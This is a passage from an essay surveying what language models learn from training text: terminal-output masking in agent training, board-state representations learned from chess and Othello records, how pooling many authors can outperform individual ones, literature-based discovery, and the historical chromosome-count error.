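Masking can also make a model worse at predicting what its commands will do. In *Don't Mask the Environment*, Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two Qwen3 models on 50,000 terminal sessions, in which terminal output made up about 45% of the tokens. With the usual masking, the models predicted this output worse than they had before fine-tuning. At first, a training step that improved the prediction of commands also tended to improve the prediction of output, but within 20 steps the two effects were almost unrelated. Masked training then kept improving the prediction of commands while the prediction of output got worse.

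### Training on the replies

The same experiment included a version without masking. The two versions solved similar numbers of tasks after fine-tuning, but their results differed after identical reinforcement learning. The smaller unmasked model did better than its masked counterpart on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 difficult terminal tasks. The larger unmasked model solved slightly fewer tasks than its masked counterpart on a single attempt, but with 16 attempts at each task it solved 27.0% at least once, compared with 23.6% for the masked model.

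Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, put the replies into the loss during reinforcement learning itself. Ordinary reinforcement learning learns little from failure, and at first their 8-billion-parameter model often failed more than 85% of its attempts. But a failed attempt still contains accurate records of what each command did. The percentages of Terminal-Bench tasks solved on one attempt in both studies were:

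| Study and starting model | Replies masked | Replies in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 4 billion parameters | 5.6 | 7.2 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 8 billion | 12.3 | 11.0 |
| Shrivastava and colleagues, 8 billion | 2.7 | 5.2 |
| Shrivastava and colleagues, 8 billion, first trained on expert sessions | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| Shrivastava and colleagues, 14 billion | 5.2 | 10.8 |

These scores are low, and the differences come from few successes. Shrivastava and colleagues made 445 attempts with each model, so the increase from 2.7% to 5.2% is a rise from 12 successes to 23. The model already trained on expert sessions gained one success. On their easier tests, where success was more common, training on replies also gave better results in every case.

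The effect on prediction was much clearer. Shrivastava and colleagues measured the loss on terminal replies in sessions that a different, larger model had produced. Training the 8-billion-parameter model to predict replies lowered its loss from 0.29 to 0.07 nats per token on tasks like those in training, and by about 30% on two sets of less familiar tasks. Reinforcement learning with masking made the model better at the tasks but hardly changed the loss, so it taught the model which commands work but little about what they do.

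In another test they removed the rewards and trained an already competent model only on replies. Its success rate rose by up to 10 points on three sets of tasks but fell by 4 points on a fourth. For the less familiar tasks, they also had to remove sessions with badly formed commands, because otherwise the model mostly learned to predict its own errors. They suspect the method works best when replies are closely tied to the last command, as when a Python script prints an error that points to the faulty line.

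Unlike a model in pretraining, an agent also affects which records it learns from. When Shrivastava and colleagues gave the replies too much weight in the loss, some models settled into sessions whose output was easy to predict but useless.

Replies also contain noise, such as random identification numbers and arbitrary product names. The usual loss gives the strongest training signal on tokens to which the model gave low probability, because the signal is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, used a loss whose signal is p(1 − p), which is close to zero for very unlikely tokens. With this and other changes, a small model's success rate rose from 70.0% to 77.9% in a simulated household and from 60.6% to 68.6% in a simulated online shop.

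This may suit agents, but a loss that gives little weight to noise will also tend to give little weight to facts to which the model gives a low probability. If a model gives the correct 6 only a 5% chance, the gradient would be 20 times smaller than with the usual loss. The new loss also favours the most common outcome over the right frequencies, so it would be a poor way to learn that home teams win 54% of matches.

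Agents can also learn from replies before any reinforcement learning. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), agents started from expert demonstrations, tried other actions at each point and recorded what happened. For example, if an agent enters an invalid date while booking a flight, the website returns an error message. The models learned to predict these results and then to imitate the experts. This worked better than imitation alone with all three models in all eight environments. The largest gain was 18 points, in online shopping. Gains in answering questions with a search engine were only 1 to 3 points, which fits the results on masking search text, although scores for different tasks aren't strictly comparable.

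These results don't rule out the danger of invented replies, but success rates rose in most of the tests, and they should have fallen if agents had often made up replies instead of reading them. In normal use, the software around an agent also stops it after each command and inserts the real reply.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains models to write the replies an agent would otherwise get from a real computer. One model is given the current state of a Linux terminal and a user's keystrokes, and has to predict exactly what the terminal will show next. Agents can then practise in this simulation. Its replies look like recorded output, but no computer has run the commands, so an agent that trains on them can also learn the simulator's mistakes.

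## What models learn from game records

Unlike an execution trace, a chess record reflects a player's judgment in nearly every move. The rules limit which moves players can choose and usually determine who has won. Online archives hold billions of such games, commonly in Portable Game Notation (PGN), which *ChessGPT* (2023) describes as a standard plain-text format.

### A four-move game, token by token

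Here is an invented game between two amateurs, with the header's punctuation simplified:

```
White "Anna", Black "Ben", Result "1-0", WhiteElo "1510", BlackElo "1310"
1. e4 e5 2. Bc4 Nc6 3. Qh5 Nf6 4. Qxf7# 1-0
```

Each number is followed by a move by White and a reply by Black. "Qh5" moves the queen to the square h5, where it attacks a pawn next to Ben's king. Ben attacks the queen with a knight instead of defending the pawn, and Anna takes the pawn, giving checkmate.

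| Tokens | What fixes them | What a model can learn by predicting them |
|---|---|---|
| Names | Who played | Very little |
| 1510 and 1310 | A formula applied to earlier results | How strong the players are |
| Moves such as Qh5 | The player's choice among the legal moves | Which moves are legal, where the pieces are, and what players of this strength tend to do |
| x (a capture) and # (checkmate) | The rules, given the moves | What each move does to the position |
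| 1-0 (White won) | The rules, given the moves, unless a player resigns or the players agree to a draw | Which positions tend to win |

The ratings follow a system called Elo, in which a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76%, counting a draw as half a win. The ratings also help predict the moves. Ben's knight move is a common mistake among beginners, but a master would almost never make it.

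The moves carry information about the board, though the text never shows it. Anna's queen can reach h5 only because her first move took a pawn out of its way. To avoid giving probability to illegal moves, a model has to track at least roughly where the pieces are.

### Othello without opinions

When a model is trained on human games, what it learned about the rules is hard to separate from what it learned about the players. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem in *Emergent World Representations* by generating 20 million Othello games in which a program picked legal moves at random. Othello players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour.

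These records contain no player's opinion. If ten moves are legal, the best possible prediction gives each 10%, for a loss of 2.3 nats, so the model, called Othello-GPT, can learn only which moves are legal. It saw each game as a list of squares and received no information about the board or the rules. On new games, its top choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorization can't explain this, because the error rate was only 0.02% when Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data.

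They then looked for a representation of the board inside the model. At each layer, a language model computes a list of numbers called a hidden state. A probe is a separate, much smaller model trained to predict some quantity from the hidden state, here whether a given square is black, white or empty. A small neural network used as a probe was wrong on 1.7% of squares at the best layer, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained model. Linear probes, which can only take weighted sums of the numbers, were wrong more than 20% of the time.

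*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that Othello-GPT mainly represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. The earlier linear probes had been trained to read whether a disc was black or white. Working out the colour from what the model represents also requires knowing whose turn it is, and a weighted sum can't combine the two facts correctly. When linear probes were trained to read "mine", "yours" or "empty" instead, accuracy reached 99.6%.

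A probe can find information that the model never uses, so both teams also edited the hidden state. Li and colleagues changed it until the probe's output showed a board with one disc flipped, while the list of moves stayed the same. They compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. Counting both illegal moves and missing legal ones, the predictions contained an average of 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. The method worked just as well for boards that no legal game could produce. Nanda and colleagues got similar results simply by adding the probe's "mine" or "yours" direction to the hidden state. This is strong evidence that the model uses its representation of the board to choose moves.

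### Doubts about the board

A simple baseline can account for some of the probes' accuracy. Garg (2026) calculated in *How High Is 0.6?* that guessing the board from who placed each disc, while ignoring all later colour changes, gets about 80% of squares right. A linear probe for black and white did worse, at 74%. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" reached 99%, which closes more than nine tenths of the gap between the baseline and perfect accuracy, so the main finding still holds.

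*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarizes the usual account, in which the model first updates its internal representation of the board and then works out the legal moves from it. But Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of a game, the model often computed the right legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. As the board fills up, it becomes more likely that every empty square is a legal move, so the model may only need to know which squares are empty. Editing the board representation still changed the predictions late in the game, which suggests that the model uses both methods.

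Othello-GPT also follows the rules imperfectly. Its top choice is almost always legal, but *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) found that the model gives illegal moves up to about 7% of the probability near the end of a game. Probes on the hidden state could still identify illegal moves and which rule each one broke.

Learning these rules from records alone takes a lot of games. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on random games. With 20,000 games, the models chose an illegal move 24% to 38% of the time, and with two million, 8% to 16%. Only the full dataset brought errors below 0.1%. Models already trained on ordinary text usually did worse on the smaller datasets. A web corpus may contain enough chess games for a model to learn the rules from them, but for a less popular game it would probably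 depend on someone's written explanation.

A web corpus also mixes games with different rules. *MetaOthello* (2026) trained models on several variants of Othello at once. These models predicted moves almost as well as models trained on one variant. Linear probes could recover the board state in every variant, though somewhat less accurately than in single-game models.

### Legal moves in human games

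Li and colleagues also trained a version of Othello-GPT on about 112,000 games by human players, mostly from championships. Its top choice of move was illegal 5.17% of the time, partly because the dataset was smaller and partly because human games cover the possible positions very unevenly. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues tested whether models treat two sequences of moves alike when they lead to the same board. The model trained on random games did well, but the one trained on championship games often accepted a move after one sequence and rejected it after another that led to the same board.

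Chess models show the same weakness in adversarial tests. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 models on random or real games. Those trained on the largest datasets chose legal moves more than 99.7% of the time in ordinary tests. The researchers then had each model play an opponent that always picked the legal move most likely to provoke an illegal reply. This opponent succeeded in 97% of games against a model trained on ten million random games. A model trained on 16 million human games from the website Lichess had learned the rules best for the positions that people actually reach. The opponent succeeded against it in about 39% of games that began with familiar moves and 86% of those that began with 30 random moves by each side.

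Balogh and Jelasity also doubt that chess models use the board that probes find. In another test, the opponent picked moves that made the probe's reading of the board as inaccurate as possible. When the Lichess model replied with an illegal move, that move was legal on the probe's board only 19% of the time. The model therefore usually played the illegal move even though the probe's board was accurate enough to rule it out.

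An earlier experiment suggests the opposite. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained models of 25 and 50 million parameters on 16 million Lichess games, with moves read one character at a time. A linear probe recovered the contents of 99.6% of squares from the larger model's hidden state. Karvonen then erased a piece from the hidden state when the model was about to move it, but left the text unchanged. This edit raised the share of the model's moves that were legal on a board without the piece from 41% to 92%. Without the edit, most of the illegal moves were attempts to move the missing piece.

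The two results may be compatible. Karvonen edited the middle layers, where probes decoded the board best, while Balogh and Jelasity decoded it from the last layer, where the model may already have computed its move.

### A player's strength

Karvonen's models had no access to the players' ratings, but estimating them would help a model predict the next move. A linear probe on the larger model's hidden state could tell whether White was rated below 1550 or above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for the same kind of probe on an untrained model. This resembles Andreas's toy encyclopedia, where the network learned to tell which type of author was writing.

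The model's estimate of the players' skill affects how well it plays. Karvonen averaged the hidden states from 2,000 games by strong players, subtracted the average from 2,000 games by weak players, and added the difference to the model's hidden states while it played Stockfish, a chess program, at its weakest setting. From the normal starting position, this raised the larger model's score only from 69.6% to 72.3%. When games began with 20 random moves, the score rose from 16.7% to 43.2%. A skill probe classified 99.4% of these games as played by weak players, so the model had probably been predicting the bad moves weak players would make, even though it could play better.

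Another model in this line of work trained on games in which a strong engine (a chess-playing program) always played White. According to *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025), the model's estimated rating is 2000 when it plays White but 1301 overall. The rules and the board are the same for both sides, so most of the difference must come from whose moves the model learned to imitate.

### Chess games in general-purpose models

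Developers rarely say which records they train on, but OpenAI has disclosed one example. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) states in an appendix that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games in PGN, and only games with players rated 1800 or higher. This filter uses ratings, which are recorded facts, to choose whose judgments the model will imitate. It also removes most crude mistakes, along with the punishing replies that would show why strong players avoid them.

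Some collections also include games between engines. *ChessGPT* describes one with three million such games. A program computes every move, so the games are recorded text from beginning to end, and a model can learn moves beyond any human player's ability by copying them.

General-purpose models have become much better at playing full games of chess. *LLM CHESS* (2025) tested more than 50 models on choosing moves and other actions in a conversation, and OpenAI's o3, on a low reasoning setting, was rated 758. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) rated Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2201 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 2071, based on 32 games each. The median grandmaster is rated 2730 on the same scale. The two studies used different tests, so the difference between their ratings is only a rough measure of progress, and Google and OpenAI have since released newer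 models.

These ratings are weak evidence about the effect of pretraining on game records. The models in the 2026 test reasoned at length before each move, and their developers had trained them in other ways after pretraining. Their training data probably also included a great deal of chess instruction.

### Better moves than the players know

A language model that learns to track the board has made a modest discovery, because anyone who knows the rules can work out the position from the moves. No token states where Ben's king stands at the end of the game, but Ben could have said. Nobody had looked at most of the boards in the random Othello games, so no author knew those positions, but they are as trivial as the return values in Meta's traces. A player's strength is harder to infer from the moves, but Lichess had already calculated it.

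It would be more impressive if a model learned that a move most players reject is the better one. Suppose 1,000 games between people reach the same position, and for simplicity none ends in a draw. White plays move A in 900 of them and wins 45%, and plays move B in the other 100 and wins 60%. At the move token, the best prediction is 90% for A, however bad A is. At the result token, the best prediction is a 45% chance of a White win after A and 60% after B. The moves therefore teach a model what players believe, and only the result directly rewards it for learning that they are wrong. (When a game ends in checkmate, the "#" gives away the result slightly earlier.)

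In PGN, however, the header gives the result before the moves, so a model can copy the final "1-0" from the header and learn nothing from predicting it. But the result also helps the model predict the moves. In the example, White chose B in 12.9% of the games White won and 7.5% of those White lost, and a model that learns this difference will have a lower training loss. The information still comes from the result, but the model learns it by predicting the moves.

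Each game, like each football result, is weak evidence. Even with 100 games for B, the gap of 15 percentage points is only about three standard errors. Stronger players may also prefer B, which would make it win more often even if it were no better. A model could allow for this if it had the players' ratings. Results also show only what works against the opponents in the data. Anna's early queen attack wins many games against players like Ben and few against masters.

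Results can also depend on beliefs. Players resign because they think the game is lost. If everyone wrongly considered a certain type of position hopeless and resigned in it, the recorded results would confirm the mistake.

Neither Li and colleagues nor Karvonen tested whether a model had learned better play from results. Finzi and colleagues came closer when they trained models on Lichess games and tested how well the models could sort positions into nine groups by Stockfish's evaluation, from winning for one side to winning for the other. But most players can see that a side with an extra queen is winning, so a good score on typical positions doesn't show that a model knows more than those players do.

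For a better test, researchers could train two models on the same human games, one with the true results and one with the results shuffled, and leave out engine games and written commentary. They would then need positions in which a long engine search shows that strong players usually choose the wrong move. If the model with true results predicted more wins after the better move and the other model didn't, it must have learned something from the results that the players had missed. Winning more games than the players would not be enough to show this, because a model can do that just by averaging out their individual blunders.

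## Truths that can be learned from what authors wrote

A model can learn from game results that most chess players misjudge a move. But different players make different mistakes, so a model might correct some of those mistakes from the moves alone. Even without records, then, authored text might teach a model truths that no author holds. But authors often base what they write on measurements, so it also matters whether those measurements had to be in the training data.

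### A majority of 101 authors

One author's text can't reveal more about the world than that author's beliefs do, but a corpus has many authors. Let B₁ … Bₙ be the beliefs of n authors and T₁ … Tₙ their texts. If the world W affects the texts only through the beliefs, then

I(W; T₁ … Tₙ) ≤ I(W; B₁ … Bₙ).

The limit is now what all the beliefs reveal together, which can be far more than any one of them reveals.

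Suppose 101 authors independently answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right 60% of the time. If the two answers were equally likely to begin with, one author's answer carries about 0.03 bits of information about the truth. The majority is right about 98% of the time, and its answer carries about 0.86 bits. The Marquis de Condorcet published the general theorem in 1785. If voters are independent and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, approaching certainty.

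Real authors are rarely independent in this sense. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains, authors can fail to be independent even if they never influence each other. Two authors who have never met may have read the same misleading report, so if one makes a mistake, the other is more likely to make it too.

For example, suppose the evidence is sound for 80% of questions and misleading for 20%. Each author is right 70% of the time when it is sound and 20% of the time when it is misleading, which still averages 60%. The majority of 101 authors is now almost always right when the evidence is sound and almost always wrong when it is misleading, so it is right about 80% of the time overall, and adding more authors wouldn't help. On the misleading questions, a single author picked at random would do better than the majority.

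For numerical estimates, a simple formula shows how much shared error costs. If the errors of any two estimates have a correlation of r, averaging n estimates reduces the random error only as much as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), r is typically between 0.1 and 0.3 for human forecasters. At 0.1, 101 forecasters are worth about nine independent ones, and at 0.3 about three.

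Language models share many of their errors, perhaps because they learned from similar text. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 30 rough estimates from different models were only as informative as about 1.65 independent ones, although mistakes in the answer key could have contributed to the apparent overlap.

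Voting among models does not correct misconceptions they share. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. When every model gives the same wrong answer, no measure of agreement can reveal the error. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) calls the probability of such a unanimous error the shared-error floor. As models write more of the web, a corpus will contain fewer independent opinions than its page count suggests.

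### Playing better than the players

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied whether a model that imitates a group of experts can outperform the best of them. They first proved that simple imitation isn't enough if all the experts face the same situations and contribute equally, because a model that reproduces their mixture of answers gets the average of their scores, which can't be higher than the best expert's.

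The model can do better if it favours the most common answers. A setting called temperature controls how strongly it favours them. Sampling at temperature τ raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose 40% of players choose a good move and 30% choose each of two blunders. At a temperature of 1, the model plays the good move 40% of the time. At 0.1 it does so about 90% of the time, and near zero it almost always plays the good move, as if the players had voted.

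Zhang and colleagues proved that a model sampled at a low enough temperature outperforms every expert if and only if the most common answers score better on average than the best expert. This condition holds for a single expert who sometimes answers at random and, if the test covers at least two fields, for specialists who are right in their own fields and guess elsewhere. The proofs assume unlimited data and a model that fits the data perfectly.

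To test this, they trained models with 50 million parameters on Lichess games between players rated below a certain limit. The training data included moves and results but no ratings. Each model then played 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated below 1000 and below 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500.

A model trained only on games by players rated below 1500 didn't surpass those players. Zhang and colleagues think this is because adding stronger players made the moves less varied, which left fewer differing mistakes to cancel out. The moves in common positions were less varied, but the comparison left out most of the middle of the game, where almost every position is unique.

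Sampling at a low temperature helped mainly in a few positions. For the model trained only on games by players rated below 1000, it raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This makes sense if amateurs play most positions reasonably well and different players blunder in different positions.

The training text included recorded game results, and a model trained without them would show whether they contributed to the improvement. But temperature affects only how a finished model chooses its moves, and a vote among the moves would explain the improvement without the results. The players had learned partly from winning and losing, but the games they learned from didn't have to be in the training data.

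### Authors who know one fact in five

Pooling can have a much larger effect when authors' mistakes vary more. For *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), Abreu, Zhang and colleagues invented facts about fictional people and places and simulated authors who wrote about them. In one test, each of 100 authors had true beliefs about only 20% of the facts and randomly chosen false beliefs about the rest. After training on their writing, GPT-2, a small language model, completed more than 80% of the facts correctly at a temperature of zero. About four in five authors were wrong about any given fact, but their mistakes differed, so the truth was usually the most common answer.

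Such a vote gives the wrong answer when a misconception is widely shared, but a model can still get the answer right if experts write most of the text on their own subjects. Suppose a lawyer is right about 90% of legal questions and 50% of medical ones, and a doctor the reverse. Each averages 70% on a test with equal numbers of both. If each writes 80% of the text in their own field, a model that imitates the mixture will average 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%, even without a low temperature. If they write equally about both fields, it will average 70%. In a simulation of this kind by Abreu and colleagues, a model trained on enough authors got nearly every fact right even when each author knew only 1% of the facts.

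Cunningham (2023) notes in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* that the people who write most about conspiracy theories and pseudoscience seem to be among the least accurate on those subjects.

In all these cases, the model learns more than any one author knew, but somebody already believed each thing it learned. A vote can only choose among the answers people gave, so this kind of pooling can reach both contingent and entailed truths, but only those that some author believed. Cunningham similarly distinguishes beating the best person overall from beating whoever comes closest on each question. He argues that cancelling out errors and combining specialists can achieve only the first, which is easier.

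Averaging authors' guesses can give a true answer that none of them wrote. If half of a town guesses that a tower is 40 metres tall and the other half guesses 60, the average of 50 may be right. But next-token prediction trains a model to reproduce the guesses. At a low temperature the model would write 40 or 60, so somebody would have to calculate the average from the probabilities it gives each guess.

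### When half the answers are wrong

Mathematical errors might be easier to filter out than errors about the weather, because the right answer follows from the problem. A model that learns the method can predict the right answer but not a random slip. Right answers might therefore have an advantage even when wrong ones are equally common.

Krestnikov tested this with 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appeared twice in the training data, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one corpus the errors were random. In another, all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem followed the same false rule.

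For each problem, he then listed every wrong solution the error-generating program could have produced. A model's score was the probability it gave to the correct solution, divided by the total probability it gave to the correct solution and all the wrong ones. A model that matched the frequencies in its training data would score 50%.

| Model size (parameters) | Score with random errors | Score with one consistent false rule |
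|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% |

Only the largest model favoured right answers over random errors. On a second corpus from a different generator, a model of the same size scored 59.4%. The smaller models put some probability on solutions that never appeared in training, so their low scores don't mean that they favoured errors. On a related set of problems with no wrong answers, the smallest model scored only 64.1%.

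No model favoured right answers over the consistent false rule. Their scores were slightly below 50%, mainly because the wrong solutions were a little shorter and shorter texts tend to get higher probabilities. The models also did not favour the original wording when half of a set of Wikipedia paragraphs followed a fixed substitution, such as "Japan" for every "France". Right answers did slightly better against one false rule, which changed only the first multiplication in each problem. They received 55.6% of the probability, and Krestnikov has no tested explanation for the difference.

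The first version of this work reported a much larger effect because it compared each right answer with only one wrong answer. Suppose a model has no preference between right and wrong answers and can't tell which of ten possible errors will appear. It gives 50% to the right answer and 5% to each error, so the right answer is ten times as likely as any single error. Comparing against one error raised the 86-million-parameter model's result from 59.0% to 77.6%. The method could also show an effect where there was none. When Krestnikov increased the number of false rules from one to two, the right answer went from winning 47% of comparisons to 79%, but its share of the total probability stayed at 48%.

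A later experiment kept the same list of possible errors for each problem, about 17 on average, and changed only the method of choosing which ones appeared in the corpus. When the choice was random, models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters assigned 54% to 57% of the probability to the right answer. When the choice depended on the last digit of one number in the problem, a rule the models could learn, that share fell to between 43% and 45%. A more complicated rule that the models failed to learn gave results close to those for random errors.

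The models therefore seem to filter out errors they can't predict, whether or not a rule produced them. But the drop below 50% may only mean that the models became less confident in the right answer. One model still gave the right answer 65% of the probability when only that answer and the rule's error were counted.

Krestnikov tested these larger models on problems that weren't in the training data, so their slight preference for right answers extended to answers nobody had written down. Filtering can therefore help a model reach truths that follow from what authors wrote but that no author believes. A program computed all the solutions, so strictly speaking they are recorded text, but the model would have learned the same thing if careful and careless students had written the same characters.

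Filtering seems less likely to help with contingent truths such as yesterday's rainfall. Unless other text in the corpus gives evidence about the rainfall, a model can't predict the true figure any better than a false one.

### Fish oil and cold fingers

Some contingent truths follow from things that different authors know separately, as in the flooded road example. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson found a possible link of this kind in medical journals. He was studying Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold narrows the blood vessels in the fingers and cuts off blood flow. According to *EpiphaNet*, a few papers on Raynaud's reported that patients had thicker blood and less flexible red blood cells. Papers on fish oil reported that it made blood thinner and red cells more flexible, but they didn't mention Raynaud's. Swanson suggested that fish oil might help these patients.

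*Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) reports a trial that tested whether fish oil helps these patients. Researchers gave 32 patients daily capsules of fish oil or olive oil and cooled their hands in water. After six weeks, the median time before an attack in the fish-oil group had risen from 31 to 47 minutes. The treatment helped patients with primary Raynaud's, which has no known cause, but not those with secondary Raynaud's, which results from another disease.

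The link was therefore only a hypothesis until somebody measured the effect. Bekhuis (2006), in *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*, makes the same point about this method, now called literature-based discovery. The literature also suggests far more links than anyone could test. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* ranked possible links to Raynaud's automatically. Fish oil came 1,025th by number of shared connections and 1,512th by a measure of mutual information.

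The papers that Swanson combined depended on measurements. In a typical study from this period, *Blood Viscosity, Finger Systolic Pressure and Effect of Dazoxiben Treatment*, Sandhagen, Wegener and Hagg (1984) measured blood thickness and red-cell flexibility in ten Raynaud's patients. But Swanson's method starts with the titles of papers, which are authored text, so a corpus with every table removed could still contain the link he found.

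Gomes and Shyam (2024) defend this kind of reasoning in general in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, arguing that existing knowledge can be just as good evidence for new knowledge as direct contact with the world. The reasoning works only if the existing beliefs are true. If the fish-oil papers had been wrong about blood thickness, combining them with the Raynaud's papers would have produced a bad hypothesis.

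Abreu and colleagues tested whether language models can combine facts from different authors. For example, if one author knows only who wrote a book and another knows only where that writer was born, the model has to name the birthplace of the book's author. They trained a one-billion-parameter model on separate facts like these, along with 80,000 two-step facts that individual authors did know. The model got 34% of the new combinations right, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut based on which words appear together. When the model wrote down the intermediate step first, it got more than 60% right.

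This result is a counterexample to the claim that only recorded text can teach a model such truths. The model learned only from the statements of simulated authors, none of whom knew the combined facts. But it usually failed to combine the facts unless it wrote out the steps, so pretraining on two facts doesn't guarantee that a model will learn what follows from them.

### Materials that sound alike

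Texts can also be combined statistically, without an explicit chain of reasoning. According to *14 examples of how LLMs can transform materials science and chemistry*, Tshitoyan and colleagues trained a program called Word2Vec on materials science abstracts. The program represents each word as a list of numbers, based on the words that appear near it. They looked for compounds whose numbers were close to those for "thermoelectric", which describes materials that turn heat into electricity. A compound's numbers can be close even if no abstract calls it thermoelectric, because authors describe it in similar terms to known thermoelectric materials.

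*Identify novel elements of knowledge with word embedding* credits the 2019 study with predicting future discoveries in the field. But if a prediction counts as a discovery when researchers later study the material for the predicted use, a model could succeed by learning what researchers tend to try next. Measuring the material would show whether it works.

Radaković, Batalović and Novaković (2026), in *Word embeddings as autonomous predictors in materials design*, revisit the idea by combining the numbers for a compound's chemical elements to predict properties such as formation energy, which indicates how stable the compound is. But a program that predicts energies from words has to learn from known energies, so it needs recorded values as well as the scientific literature.

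### Sums nobody has done

There are 81 quintillion ordered pairs of ten-digit numbers, so nobody has multiplied most of them. Each product is an entailed truth that anyone who knows long multiplication can work out. A person can explain the method in a textbook, with a few worked examples, without using a calculator. A model that learned the method from this text could produce more truths that no author believes than any log could contain.

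Krestnikov provides some evidence that models learn such methods instead of memorizing answers. He tested models with at least 418 million parameters, trained only on correct solutions, on new problems. Of the probability they gave to the right answer and the listed errors combined, 96% to 99% went to the right answer. But recognizing a right answer is easier than producing one, and his models with 86 million parameters or fewer, whose training data included errors, never produced a correct solution to a multi-step arithmetic problem. All these models are tiny by current standards, so these results don't show what larger ones can do.

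Real training data also contains spreadsheets and program outputs, so it is hard to tell how much of a large model's arithmetic comes from explanations and how much from recorded answers. Some methods, such as applying rule 30 many times, take more computation than a model can do before it answers.

If every author taught the same false method, a model would learn it. But a false method in mathematics, unlike a false claim about the weather, can usually be detected because it conflicts with other methods. For example, multiplying the answer back reveals an error in division. Krestnikov added checks of this kind to his training data, and models then ranked the right answer above a consistent error more often. He didn't measure this with the improved score, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

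### What a writer doesn't notice

The world can affect a text other than through the writer's beliefs, although the inequality for authors assumes that it can't. In 2005, Peter Garrard and colleagues compared Iris Murdoch's last novel, written shortly before doctors diagnosed her with Alzheimer's disease, with two of her earlier ones. The last novel's grammar was much like that of the earlier books, but its vocabulary was noticeably poorer. The disease had apparently affected her choice of words before she knew she had it.

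Her plots and characters are authored text, but her narrowing vocabulary is closer to a thermometer reading, because it depended on the state of her brain and not on what she believed about her health. So this route does rely on recorded text, although the record is hidden in ordinary prose. A chess player's moves similarly reveal the player's strength.

A model that detects the narrower vocabulary can predict the next word better, so training rewards detecting it. To connect the pattern with a disease, however, the model would also need text identifying which writers were ill. It might then detect the same signs in somebody without a diagnosis, and so learn a contingent truth that no author believes. Other causes, such as age, tiredness and a deliberate change of style, can have similar effects, so the model could easily be wrong.

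People also have skills they can't explain. Cunningham calls this tacit knowledge and argues that a model which accurately predicts people's judgments must contain the knowledge behind them. For example, English speakers write "big red ball" rather than "red big ball", though few could state the rule. A model can learn this rule from ordinary prose, even if none of the authors has thought about it. But the rule is a truth about how people write, and tacit knowledge about anything else can only be as accurate as people's judgments.

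### The wrong number of chromosomes

From the 1920s until 1956, biology textbooks said that human cells have 48 chromosomes, when they actually have 46. The biologist Theophilus Painter had arrived at 48 by counting chromosomes under a microscope in preparations where they overlapped and were hard to tell apart. Later researchers who expected to find 48 often counted 48 too.

A model trained on the prose of 1950 would have had little chance of learning that humans have 46 chromosomes. Taking a vote among biologists or giving more weight to specialists would have given 48. The error was consistent, so nothing would have filtered it out. Combining it with the fact that chromosomes come in pairs would have produced another false belief, that there are 24 pairs. The model couldn't have calculated the true number either, because it doesn't follow from any rule that biologists had written down.

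A model may be able to detect such an error if other things people write conflict with it. If a whole town wrongly believes that its summers are getting colder, its residents may still write about earlier harvests and buying fans, and a model could combine these remarks to infer that the summers are getting warmer. The number of human chromosomes has few everyday consequences, so people's other writing was unlikely to reveal that the accepted count was wrong. Joe Hin Tjio and Albert Levan corrected it in 1956, after using a better method to spread the chromosomes apart and counting them again.

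## Whether knowledge learned from records appears in a model's statements

Suppose a language model had been trained in 1950 on textbooks, which gave the human chromosome number as 48, and on one laboratory's careful chromosome counts. It might have predicted 46 in the next row of the laboratory's table. But it would probably still have answered 48 when asked how many chromosomes a human cell has, because the training loss doesn't penalize a model for keeping one answer for tables and another for prose. To study whether real models keep such answers apart, researchers have looked inside them for information that their answers leave out, and have trained them on bare data and then asked about it in words.

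### Knowledge without words

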